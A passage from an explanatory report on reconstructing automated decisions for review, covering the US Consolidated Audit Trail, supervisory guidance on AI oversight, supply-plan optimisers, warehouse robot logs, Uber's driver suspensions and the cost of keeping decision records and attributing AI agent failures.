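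There is a good case for less paperwork when an alert is plainly mistaken. But if the analyst writes nothing, an examiner can't later tell whether the alert was dismissed carefully or carelessly, and the next analyst has to investigate the café's deposits from the beginning. FinCEN's advice is a sensible compromise, under which a bank that chooses to keep a record can usually write a short statement, adding detail for complex cases. "Deposits match till receipts for the past year" would take seconds to write and would save the next analyst from repeating the work.

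If a language-model agent does the first check, the bank should also keep a record of the original run. Khatchadourian's tests on compliance alerts, described earlier, showed that an agent may take different steps when it runs the same case again.

### Reconstructing the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within the hour. WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* recalls that regulators were unprepared and struggled to explain the fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share and option markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later. They reported that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had taken place at prices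 at least 60% away from their values moments before.

The data were scattered across systems that nobody had designed to work together. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the main sources. Brokers answered requests with "electronic blue sheets", which listed completed trades but not orders, so they omitted any order that a trader had changed or cancelled. Separate audit trails covered orders in some shares and options, and individual exchanges had their own.

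To combine such sources, investigators first had to convert them into one format, which could introduce errors. They then matched records using shared fields, such as an order number. Some sources shared no field that could identify a single order, so staff had to match those records by hand.

The joint SEC and CFTC report on the 2010 flash crash traced much of the fall in prices to a program that a fund company used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As other traders rapidly bought and resold the contracts, volume rose and the program sold faster. An investigator could see the sales accelerate from the orders alone, but would need the program's instructions to know why.

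The account was also incomplete. In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, called *spoofing*, makes supply look greater than it is, so investigators need records of cancelled orders to detect it.

### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links an order

Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of trading. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the *Consolidated Audit Trail*, or CAT, was fully in place by July 2024. The CAT covers US-listed shares and options, as well as shares traded off-exchange. Each record describes one event in the life of an order, such as its receipt, its transfer to another firm, a change, a cancellation or a trade.

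The central system joins the events in what the plan calls a "daisy chain". Suppose a broker receives an order for 5,000 shares and numbers it B81. It sends 3,000 to one exchange as R12 and 2,000 to another as R13. The broker's records link B81 to R12 and R13, and the first exchange reports receiving R12 and selling the shares. The system matches the broker's report of R12 with the exchange's, does the same for R13, and gives the whole chain one CAT order number. An investigator can then follow the order from the customer to the final trade.

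The broker and the exchange both report the same transfer. Some trading firms want to remove this duplication, which they consider wasteful. Doing so would save money, but a second report can reveal an order that the first firm omitted or numbered wrongly.

Each day's data go through the following steps, with times in New York:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 day after trading, 8:00 | Firms submit their reports |
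| 1 day, 12:00 | The system returns errors to them |
| 2 days, 8:00 | Regulators can see raw data |
| 3 days, 8:00 | Firms submit corrections |
| 6 days, 8:00 | Regulators can see corrected, linked data |

Six days is much shorter than the five months taken after the 2010 crash, but the two aren't directly comparable because the five months included analysing the data and writing the report. The CAT doesn't cover futures, so it would not have recorded the trades of the program at the centre of that report. It is a very large event log that shows what a trading program did, but investigators must still ask the firm for the program's code, its settings and the name of whoever approved them.

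Investigators can also follow one customer across several brokers without seeing a name. The broker converts the customer's social security number into a code, and a separate system converts that code into a CAT customer number. The CAT was meant to hold names and addresses too, but the SEC removed that requirement after objections over privacy and security. A regulator who needs a name must now request it from the broker.

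### What the audit trail costs, and who pays

Cost estimates for the CAT have varied enormously, partly because they cover different things:

| Estimate or budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| SEC's original proposal, across the industry | About $4 billion to build, $2.1 billion a year |
| SEC's 2016 estimate for running the CAT | $55.8 million a year |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| Revised budget for 2025, in November | $188 million |
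| Budget for 2026 | $156 million |

The first row comes from WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*, written while the SEC was considering real-time reporting. A group of technology companies claimed it could build a system for under $100 million and run it for under $100 million a year. The later budgets leave out what brokers spend preparing their reports, and the SEC was still asking brokers for that figure in April 2026.

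Growth in trading explains much of the overrun. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. The planned cost was about $3.80 per million records. The first 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million at the 2024 volume, so the budgeted cost per record was lower than planned if the two counts are comparable.

The SEC has cut costs partly by letting the exchanges keep less data. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that changes approved in March 2026 should save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The changes let the exchanges delete all CAT data after three years, and option market-makers' quotes after six months. Sarao was charged almost five years after the crash. If a similar case in shares took as long, the CAT data might already have been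 deleted, unless someone had asked to preserve them.

The dispute over payment has been just as long. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to divide the cost between the exchanges and brokers, but a federal appeals court cancelled it in July 2025. One reason, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025), was that the exchanges could pass their entire share to brokers while keeping control of the system. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2025), the ruling left the CAT intact. The exchanges kept it running on reserves they had already collected.

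In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that splits the fees equally between the exchanges, the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers. Exchanges may not create a new fee to pass on their third directly, and the charges to brokers end after March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it in the same court within days. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, filed a brief on whether to block the fees until the court rules (SIFMA, *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC*, 2026).

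Supporters point out that no other source lets US regulators follow orders across every market, including cancelled orders that may reveal spoofing. Most critics now attack how the CAT is run. Brokers pay much of the bill but have no vote on the committee that controls the budget. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, complains that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames this structure for the overruns and wants Congress to fund the system through the SEC's budget.

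The SEC has largely accepted that argument. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to take over the CAT and pay its own costs of running it with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same information as now, and the present format and linking procedures would probably continue, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal, which is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. Atkins (2026), the SEC's chairman, wrote in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that the transition would probably not finish until late 2027. Congressional funding would give the SEC a reason to control costs, but a tight budget could lead it to shorten the retention period again.

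### What supervisors expect of AI

Financial supervisors are also starting to ask how firms oversee AI systems. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published a *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* in 2026. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the toolkit advises supervisors to consider how complex a system is, how closely people oversee it, and how much harm a failure could do to clients or the market, and it suggests record-keeping as one of the areas to examine.

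Its four levels of human involvement are useful to a reviewer because each calls for different evidence:

| Level | How it works | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | A person uses the output as she sees fit | The output and her own reasons |
| Human in the loop | The system acts only if a person approves | The approval and what she saw |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person objects | Proof that someone was watching and had time to object |
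| Human out of the loop | The system acts alone | The rule, its limits and who authorised them |

The third level is the easiest to document badly. If software closes minor alerts unless an analyst objects within an hour, an empty objection field could mean that she agreed or was away from her desk. The toolkit also warns that people who oversee AI may rely on it too much.

Guideline E-23 on model risk, issued by Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026) reported in July 2026, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline covers AI and older statistical models, including those a firm buys from a supplier. Firms must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and document and monitor them. If a bank keeps old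 entries when it updates the inventory, a reviewer could use them to find which version of a supplier's model was running on the day of a credit refusal.

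## Reviewing supply plans, robot actions and driver suspensions

Logistics companies use software to plan deliveries, steer warehouse robots and manage drivers. A planner who questions a delivery plan usually has all the data but can't see why the software chose that plan, because an optimiser's output doesn't include the alternatives it rejected. Warehouse robots make about ten decisions a second, so a company may not keep a record of the one that needs review. A suspended driver often doesn't know what the company suspects or whether anyone looked at the case.

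### Finding the reason for a supply plan

Suppose a wholesaler has to send a customer 80 units. Shipping costs €2 a unit from the near warehouse and €5 from the far one, so shipping the order would cost €160 or €400. The planning software chooses the far warehouse. Its output gives the order number, the quantity, the warehouse and the cost, but doesn't explain the extra €240.

Two constraints rule out the near warehouse for this order. It can dispatch 500 units a day, but a manager has reserved 450 of them for a hospital. Company policy also forbids splitting an order between warehouses. If x is the number of units the near warehouse sends, then x ≤ 500 − 450 = 50, and x must be either 0 or 80, the size of the order. Only x = 0 satisfies both conditions.

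A reviewer can find which constraints affected the plan by changing one at a time and rerunning the optimiser. Before changing any, the reviewer should rerun it on the saved data to confirm that they still produce the original plan.

| Change | New plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 from the far warehouse | €400 |
| Double the far warehouse's capacity | 80 from the far warehouse | €400 |
| Release 29 reserved units | 80 from the far warehouse | €400 |
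| Release 30 reserved units | 80 from the near warehouse | €160 |
| Allow split orders | 50 from the near warehouse, 30 from the far one | €250 |

The reservation and the ban on splitting together produced the expensive plan, and relaxing either would have made it cheaper. A statement of reasons should therefore mention both.

The effect of a small change to a constraint can mislead a planner. Many optimisers report a *shadow price*, the saving from relaxing a constraint by one unit. If the company allowed split orders, each released unit would save €3. It does not allow them, so releasing one unit saves nothing, and a planner might wrongly conclude that the reservation was irrelevant.

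The reservation might also be a preference instead of a fixed limit. Suppose the software may use reserved units but adds a penalty of p euros for each one. Using the near warehouse then costs 160 + 30p euros, which exceeds €400 when p is above 8. In that case, the software could have used the near warehouse but sent the order elsewhere because of the penalty somebody had set for using the hospital's reserve.

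Real plans cover many orders at once, so the reviewer should compare the whole plan and its total cost after each change. To judge whether the reservation was justified, the reviewer needs the hospital's contract or the forecast the manager relied on. If the hospital took only 300 units that day, the reservation may have been sensible that morning even though it looks wasteful in hindsight.

### Asking the optimiser in plain language

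Most planners can't edit an optimisation model, so they have to ask an engineer. Microsoft's OptiGuide lets them ask a language model instead. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) explains that the language model turns a "what if" question into a change to the optimiser's input, then reruns the optimiser. "Why" questions can be answered the same way. To explain why the order did not leave from the near warehouse, the software can rerun the optimiser with the order required to leave from there. In this case, the optimiser would find no valid plan. If the near warehouse had only been more expensive, the optimiser would have returned a valid plan at a higher cost.

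Microsoft used OptiGuide to help explain decisions about where to place servers in the supply chain of its cloud business, Azure. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% and favourable comments from planners and engineers, but neither result measures time saved. To measure it, a company would have to record how long planners waited for an engineer's answer before they had the tool, and how long they spent getting and checking an answer once they had it.

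Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten is wrong, and the mistake may be hard to notice because the optimiser correctly solves a problem the planner didn't ask about. Suppose the wholesaler's planner asks what would happen if the manager released 20 reserved units. The right answer is that nothing would change, since 70 available units can't fill an order for 80. If the language model reads "20" as 20%, it releases 90 units, and the tool reports that the order would have shipped from the near warehouse. The tool should therefore show the exact change it made beside the answer.

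*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) covers a wider range of questions, such as the cost of a 15% rise in demand, whether a company could still fill every order after closing a factory, and how to reroute goods under new tariffs. It describes building a large collection of questions paired with the code that answers them. Most of these questions concern future plans. To review a past decision, the tool would have to run on the orders, capacities and constraints saved from the day of that decision.

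Language models can also help write the optimisation model from a description of the problem, as GPT-4o did for Rahman and colleagues. A reviewer then has to check the whole optimisation model, since a constraint the language model left out won't appear in any rerun.

### When a planner overrides a forecast

The 450 reserved units may come from a planner's change to a forecast. Planners often adjust the software's figures to account for events missing from its data, such as a promotion. If the system overwrites the original number, nobody can later tell whether the software or the planner caused a shortage.

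Suppose the software forecasts sales of 400 units, a planner raises the forecast to 600, and the company sells 520. The planner's forecast was off by 80 units and the software's by 120, so the change made the forecast more accurate. A reviewer can make this comparison only if the company kept both forecasts. A specific reason for the change also helps, because a reviewer can check "Promotion from 6 June, confirmed by sales" but not "market knowledge".

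Fixed reason codes let a manager compare results across many changes. For example, adjustments for promotions might reduce the average error from 90 units to 60, while those marked "other" raise it from 40 to 55. The manager could then question the adjustments marked "other" without discouraging those for promotions.

Sales figures can make such comparisons unfair. If the company had ignored the planner and stocked only 400 units, it could have sold no more than 400, and the software's forecast would have looked perfect. The record should therefore include both forecasts, the sales and when stock ran out.

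### Reconstructing what a warehouse robot did

A robot's log may show that it stopped suddenly without showing what it had detected. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a framework called TRACE, which is unrelated to a record format for AI agents of the same name. It builds the record in four layers:

1. The perception layer links each object it detects to the sensor readings behind it.
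2. The belief layer records what the robot inferred from those objects, such as a blocked aisle.
3. The action layer records the chosen action, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it.
4. The verification layer compares the intended movement with the actual one and writes a time-stamped record.

In one simulated case, the robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away, estimated the collision risk at 0.70 and stopped. The record also shows that it would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator can compare those limits with the site's safety rules.

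Temel counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains three things:

DR(d) = 1[action in log] × 1[alternatives in log] × 1[reason in log]

Each term is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is missing, so one missing item makes the result 0. The result measures whether the entries exist, not whether they are true. If the robot mistakes a worker for a box, the log can still score 1 even though its record of what was in the aisle is false.

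The test used a computer simulation of a warehouse measuring 50 by 30 metres, with 100 decisions in each of five situations, such as a pedestrian crossing or a forklift approaching. Temel reports that 98.1% of the 500 decisions were reconstructable, but also says that 23 were not, which would make the figure 95.4%. He set the simulation to cut off the stated reason in 2% of decisions and to fail to produce the alternative conditions in 2.5%. The expected score is therefore about 98% if only the first fault counts and about 95.5% if both do, so the result mainly reflects the failure rates he chose.

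Temel also compares TRACE with attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, but he estimated their scores from their design without running them. No accident investigator has tried to use the records, and he acknowledges that the metrics don't show whether investigators would find the records useful.

Creating the record took about 0.1 milliseconds per decision. At ten decisions a second, that is roughly 0.1% of the available time, not the 1% the paper gives. A real robot's computer may be slower, but even ten times the delay would use only 1% of each cycle.

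Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each decision produces 2–5 kilobytes of records, or up to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) over six months, before compression. He suggests keeping full details for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions that the system has flagged. But if a worker reported an injury three days later and the robot's software had treated the incident as routine, only a summary would remain for a review. It would be safer to keep the full record whenever a person was within a few metres of the robot.

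### What counted as human review at Uber

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's dismissals of drivers for alleged fraud were fully automated. Uber's software flagged suspicious activity, and the company said a specialist team then investigated each case. Drivers lost their accounts only if two members of the team agreed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions counted as fully automated because Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner* (2023) reports.

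The appeal court wanted evidence that the review had worked as Uber described. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the review team worked in Kraków and that nobody spoke to the drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures to show that the team had contacted temporarily blocked drivers before deciding whether to make the block permanent. A pro-driver account in the AI Incident Database adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

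A hearing can matter a great deal in these cases. Suppose software flags a driver for adding six kilometres to a trip. An employee in another country who looks only at the map sees an inflated fare. The driver could explain that the police had closed a bridge, and the employee could confirm the closure in minutes.

A company that wants to prove its review of driver suspensions is real should keep the driver's reply and the reviewers' notes as well as their approvals. Notes that contain facts missing from the original alert are good evidence that somebody investigated.

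### What Uber and Ola had to explain

The court decided three linked cases that day, including one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. The court granted most of the requests. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the overall weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, since the companies could disclose part of the information.

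However, the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because software can be decisive even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data-protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the court's limit, if Uber had proved that its team really investigated, the drivers would have lost both their right to this explanation and their complaint about automated dismissal.

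Drivers did not get the information immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar practices. The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority confirmed it four days later. It followed complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found two violations between 2018 and 2022. Uber had made fully automated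 decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about those decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October.

The authority objected to temporary blocks for suspected fraud and to both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. This is a stronger finding than the appeal court's, which was that a review existed but Uber could not show it was meaningful.

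Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only low-rating deactivations in that year, so it leaves out drivers temporarily blocked for suspected fraud.

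Uber's logs could settle the dispute over permanent deactivations. For each of the 126 drivers, they should show whether an employee opened the file before the account closed, what the employee looked at and who entered the decision. A later entry would not help Uber, because the driver would already have lost the account.

The Dutch authority's draft guidance on human intervention requires a person who has real authority to overrule the software and uses that authority when necessary, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

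### Challenging pay and the allocation of trips

Pay disputes are harder to reconstruct than suspensions because a driver may never learn about a trip that went to someone else. Matching drivers with passengers can also be an optimisation problem, such as minimising total travel time to passengers. Suppose driver A is 2 minutes from passenger 1 and 3 minutes from passenger 2, while driver B is 4 and 9 minutes away. Sending A to passenger 2 and B to passenger 1 takes 7 minutes in total, compared with 11 if A goes to the closer passenger. If passenger 1's trip pays more, A loses money because of where B was. A's own data would not show this, so a reviewer needs the positions of both drivers and the rule for comparing the matches.

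The law on pay is also less settled. In 2021, the court of first instance treated Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, by the drivers' union ADCU. In a newer and broader collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants allege that Uber breaks the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions whenever its software assigns a trip or sets the driver's pay for it.

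### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to tell people who work through apps about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can obtain a human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that the directive bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. A reviewer may therefore find useful evidence in the consultation papers, including the company's account, given before any dispute arose, of what a system would do.

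The directive also limits the evidence a platform may collect. Platforms can't process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or track workers when they are off duty, even if doing so would make the record more complete.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. The table combines reporting by Human Rights Watch with 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian article based on a survey by the news site EUobserver.

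| Countries | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia | Adopted the rules in time |
| Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden | Had adopted parts of them |
| Cyprus, Malta | Already had laws on platform workers' employment status |
| France | Labour minister had acknowledged that it would be late |
| Germany and seven others | Had published no draft law by late November |

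The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court, but that does not immediately help a suspended courier. A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains the rules. A courier suspended in Germany in December 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on existing German law and the GDPR, whose right to an explanation is limited if the Amsterdam court's reading is correct.

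## Estimating what reconstruction costs

Staff time is usually the easiest cost to count when an organisation reviews a benefit claim, a coverage refusal or a driver's suspension. Staff have to find evidence, interpret it and check the result. Delay, wrong conclusions and the affected person's own work also cost money, but much of this never appears in the organisation's accounts.

| Cost | Example | Who usually pays |
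|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Restoring a backup, requesting a supplier's log | The organisation, including any charge by the supplier |
| Interpreting it | Working out which rule or step led to a refusal | The organisation, or the person if she hires an expert |
| Checking it | A second reading of the file, or a replay | The organisation, an auditor or a regulator |
| Delay | No payments during an appeal | Mostly the person, though the organisation may owe interest or penalties |
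| Wrong conclusions | Upholding a wrong refusal, or repairing the wrong part of the software | The person, and anyone the remaining fault affects later |
| Work passed to the person | Looking for payslips from five years ago | The person |

An organisation can save money by leaving others to pay, as the Post Office could by not requesting Horizon's audit data.

Delay can be expensive for the person even if the review takes little work. Suppose the claimant whose housing payment stopped borrows €700 at the start of each month to replace it, at 20% annual interest. After six months she owes about €245 in interest, roughly what an office pays for four hours of work at €60 an hour. Some delays are far longer. Parents in the Dutch childcare-benefit recovery could expect to wait three years for their complete files.

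### When records pay for themselves

A decision record costs a little for every decision but saves time only on those that somebody reviews. Records pay for themselves when

N × r × (h₀ − h₁) × w > N × k + F

where:

- N is the number of decisions in a year;
- r is the review rate;
- h₀ and h₁ are the average hours per review without and with records;
- w is the cost of an hour of staff time;
- k is the cost of writing and storing one record;
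- F is the fixed cost for the year, such as software and training.

The left side is the value of the time saved, and the right side is what the records cost.

The following figures are invented. An office makes 200,000 decisions a year and reviews 1.5% of them, or 3,000. A review takes six hours without records and two with them. An hour of staff time costs €60, each record costs €1.20, and the fixed cost is €300,000.

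| Case | Time saved | Cost of records | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records for every decision | €720,000 | €540,000 | Gain of €180,000 |
| The same, but records save only one hour per review | €180,000 | €540,000 | Loss of €360,000 |
| Full records only for the 20% of decisions that draw 80% of reviews | €576,000 | €348,000 | Gain of €228,000 |

In the first case, the office would save €48 million if it reviewed every decision. Dividing the €540,000 cost by that amount gives a break-even review rate of 1.125%, or 2,250 reviews a year.

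Keeping full records for only some decisions gives the best result here, but the office has to predict which ones people will dispute. The other 600 reviews still take six hours each. If the chosen 20% of decisions drew less than about 73% of the reviews, the office would do better to keep full records for every decision.

The review rate has to be a share of all the decisions the office records, but the 12% appeal rate for Medicare Advantage is a share of refusals only. If an office refused one application in eight and 12% of the refused applicants appealed, its review rate would be 1.5%. Rates can be much higher after a scandal. According to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch upper house, nearly 14,000 of almost 70,000 parents objected after a full assessment, or about 20%.

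A few long reviews can account for most of the average review time. If 18 of 20 reviews take two hours and the other two take 42 hours each, the average is six hours. Records that halve the short reviews but do nothing for the long ones would save an average of only 0.9 hours per review, and the office would lose money. The average should also include reviews that staff abandoned for lack of evidence. Their hours may be low only because nobody finished them, so the office should note how many there were.

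### What the formula leaves out

Records may deter careless decisions, because staff know that somebody could later read their reasons. That would lower the review rate, and anyone who put only the new rate into the formula would miss the reviews that records had prevented. It is better to use separate rates, r₀ without records and r₁ with them:

Saving = N × (r₀h₀ − r₁h₁) × w

If records cut the invented office's review rate from 1.5% to 1.2%, the saving rises from €720,000 to €792,000. But clear records may also encourage appeals. If the review rate rises to 2.5%, the saving falls to €480,000 and the office loses €60,000, although more people may get wrong decisions corrected.

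The formula does not count those corrections as a benefit. Suppose the office finds from its records that it wrongly refused 60 claimants, and it pays them €1,000 each. Its accounts show €60,000 of extra spending, although it already owed that money. An office that considers only its own budget would therefore treat these payments as a reason not to keep records.

The formula also omits mass errors such as Robodebt. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance each year of an error that leads to 20,000 extra reviews. If records save four hours on each review, they save €4.8 million in a year when the error occurs, which adds €240,000 to the expected annual saving. The benefit could be larger if the records let staff find everyone affected with a single search, or smaller if the error also corrupted the records.

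Counting the time of the people affected can also change the result. If records save the office only one hour per review, the office loses €360,000. If they also save each of the 3,000 people six hours of searching, worth €20 an hour, the total gain to those people equals the office's loss. The office still bears that loss, so it may not keep the records unless a law or a funder requires it.

### How long people take to find an agent's mistake

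The hours per review are often the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Some of the best measurements come from *failure attribution*, a narrower task in which researchers read the log of a failed AI agent to find the step where it went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts examine 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, the experts looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes of combined time per failure. The researchers left out many of one system's runs because its long logs were hard to annotate. Including them would probably have raised the average.

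*TRAIL* (2025) gives a similar figure of 30–40 minutes per log. Annotators received $12.66 per log, or $19–25 an hour. An organisation that needed an engineer would probably pay much more.

These times cover reading a log that somebody has already collected. They leave out searching for missing evidence, establishing who authorised the agent to act, and deciding whether the outcome was lawful, so using 27 minutes in the formula as the length of a whole review would be wrong.

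A single reading is also not very reliable. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15–30% of their answers. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, two people who independently read the same log chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two experts then had to settle the disagreements, which adds to the time checking takes.

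Which agent is blamed can also depend on how the decisive error is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later. The invention is the decisive error under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. A reviewer who has to say which supplier was responsible should choose between these definitions before reading the log.

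Even finished labels contain mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's annotators had marked related errors inconsistently, sometimes at the tool call and sometimes at the model's step, and that some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked.

### How much of this work models can do

The best automated method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested in 2025 found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. Newer methods do better, but their success depends heavily on the kind of error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learns from labelled failures. It found 90.9% of errors planted by researchers, but only 27.1% and 37.5% in two sets of natural failures. A supplier's claim of 90% accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on real cases.

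Finding the right step in a long log also remains difficult. The best method on the full LongRCA Bench found the exact step in 24.1% of cases. With stronger language models, the same method reached 30.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 31.5% (Kimi K3) on 200 selected logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on TRAIL's logs GPT-4o, a much older model, came within two steps of the right one in 18% of cases but never found the exact step.

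One reason is that the consequences of a mistake are often easier to see than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, give the example of an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately is likely to pick one of the failed recoveries as the mistake. Their method adds some of the suspicion about a later step to the earlier steps that step drew on. It found the exact step of the mistake in 23–48% of cases across four sets of natural failures.

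What the log contains also makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures, along with the instructions and messages each agent had received and details of the system's setup. Their log-reading agent found the exact step in 17% of cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when given the full log. They also judged that at least 21% of Zhang, Yin and colleagues' 184 failures could not be reliably explained from outputs alone, however long somebody spent on them.

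Replay raised the share of exact steps further, from 30% to 33%. The software proposed up to three possible mistakes, changed the input to correct each one, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the gain justified the extra runs.

Models may be more useful for narrowing the search. On one of Duan and colleagues' sets of natural failures, the right step was among the model's top three in 77.8% of cases. The logs had only about nine steps each, so a random choice of three would have included the right step in about 35%.

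Suppose that reading a whole log takes 27 minutes and checking three suggested steps takes nine, a figure invented for this example. If a reader always notices when the right step is not among the three and then reads the whole log, the average time falls to about 15 minutes, which saves €12 per log at €60 an hour. A reader who doesn't notice will finish in nine minutes with the wrong answer.

Researchers already use language models to reduce manual review. For *ReCast* (2026), three models voted on which step caused each of 1,496 failures. At least two agreed on 1,112 of them, so people had to review only the other 384. But models can agree on the wrong step, particularly when a later symptom is more obvious than the original mistake. An organisation that used this method for reviews should also have people check a random sample of the cases where the models agreed.

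*Failure as a Process* (2026) used a more cautious method because its 1,794 runs contained more than 63,000 steps. A model drafted the labels and cited evidence for them, then two people read each failed run in full and decided every label. This method is closer to what an appeal needs. The two people usually agreed, though starting from the same draft may have increased their agreement.

### What each sector has measured

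The available figures measure such different things that they can't show which sector's reviews are cheapest.

| Field | Closest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 14.5 hours per objection file | Dutch staff's estimate for compiling and redacting a file, without judging the case |
| Healthcare | About 14 hours a week per US physician | Paperwork for prior authorisations and medication refills, including routine requests |
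| Finance | $156 million in 2026 | The budget for the whole US audit trail |
| Logistics | No measured figure | None |
| Failed AI agents | About 27 minutes per failure | Experts' time spent finding the decisive error |

Only the last row gives a measured time for individual cases, and it covers one part of a review. Healthcare and finance have figures for related work but no measured time for reconstructing one alert, coverage refusal or credit decision. The Dutch estimate comes closest to the cost of a real review.

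An organisation without its own timings can still use the formula to work out how much time records would have to save to break even. With the other invented figures unchanged, the answer is three hours per review. Saving that much is unlikely if staff already find the evidence for most reviews within an hour, but more plausible if they regularly spend half a day restoring backups and writing to suppliers.

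## Designing a structured decision record

Records can recover their cost only if they shorten reviews, and a record that lacks the disputed fact won't do that. The designer should therefore start with what readers need to do, work out the questions they will ask, and choose fields that answer those questions. The designer then decides who fills in each field and when, how long to keep the record, who may read it, and how to show that nobody has changed it.

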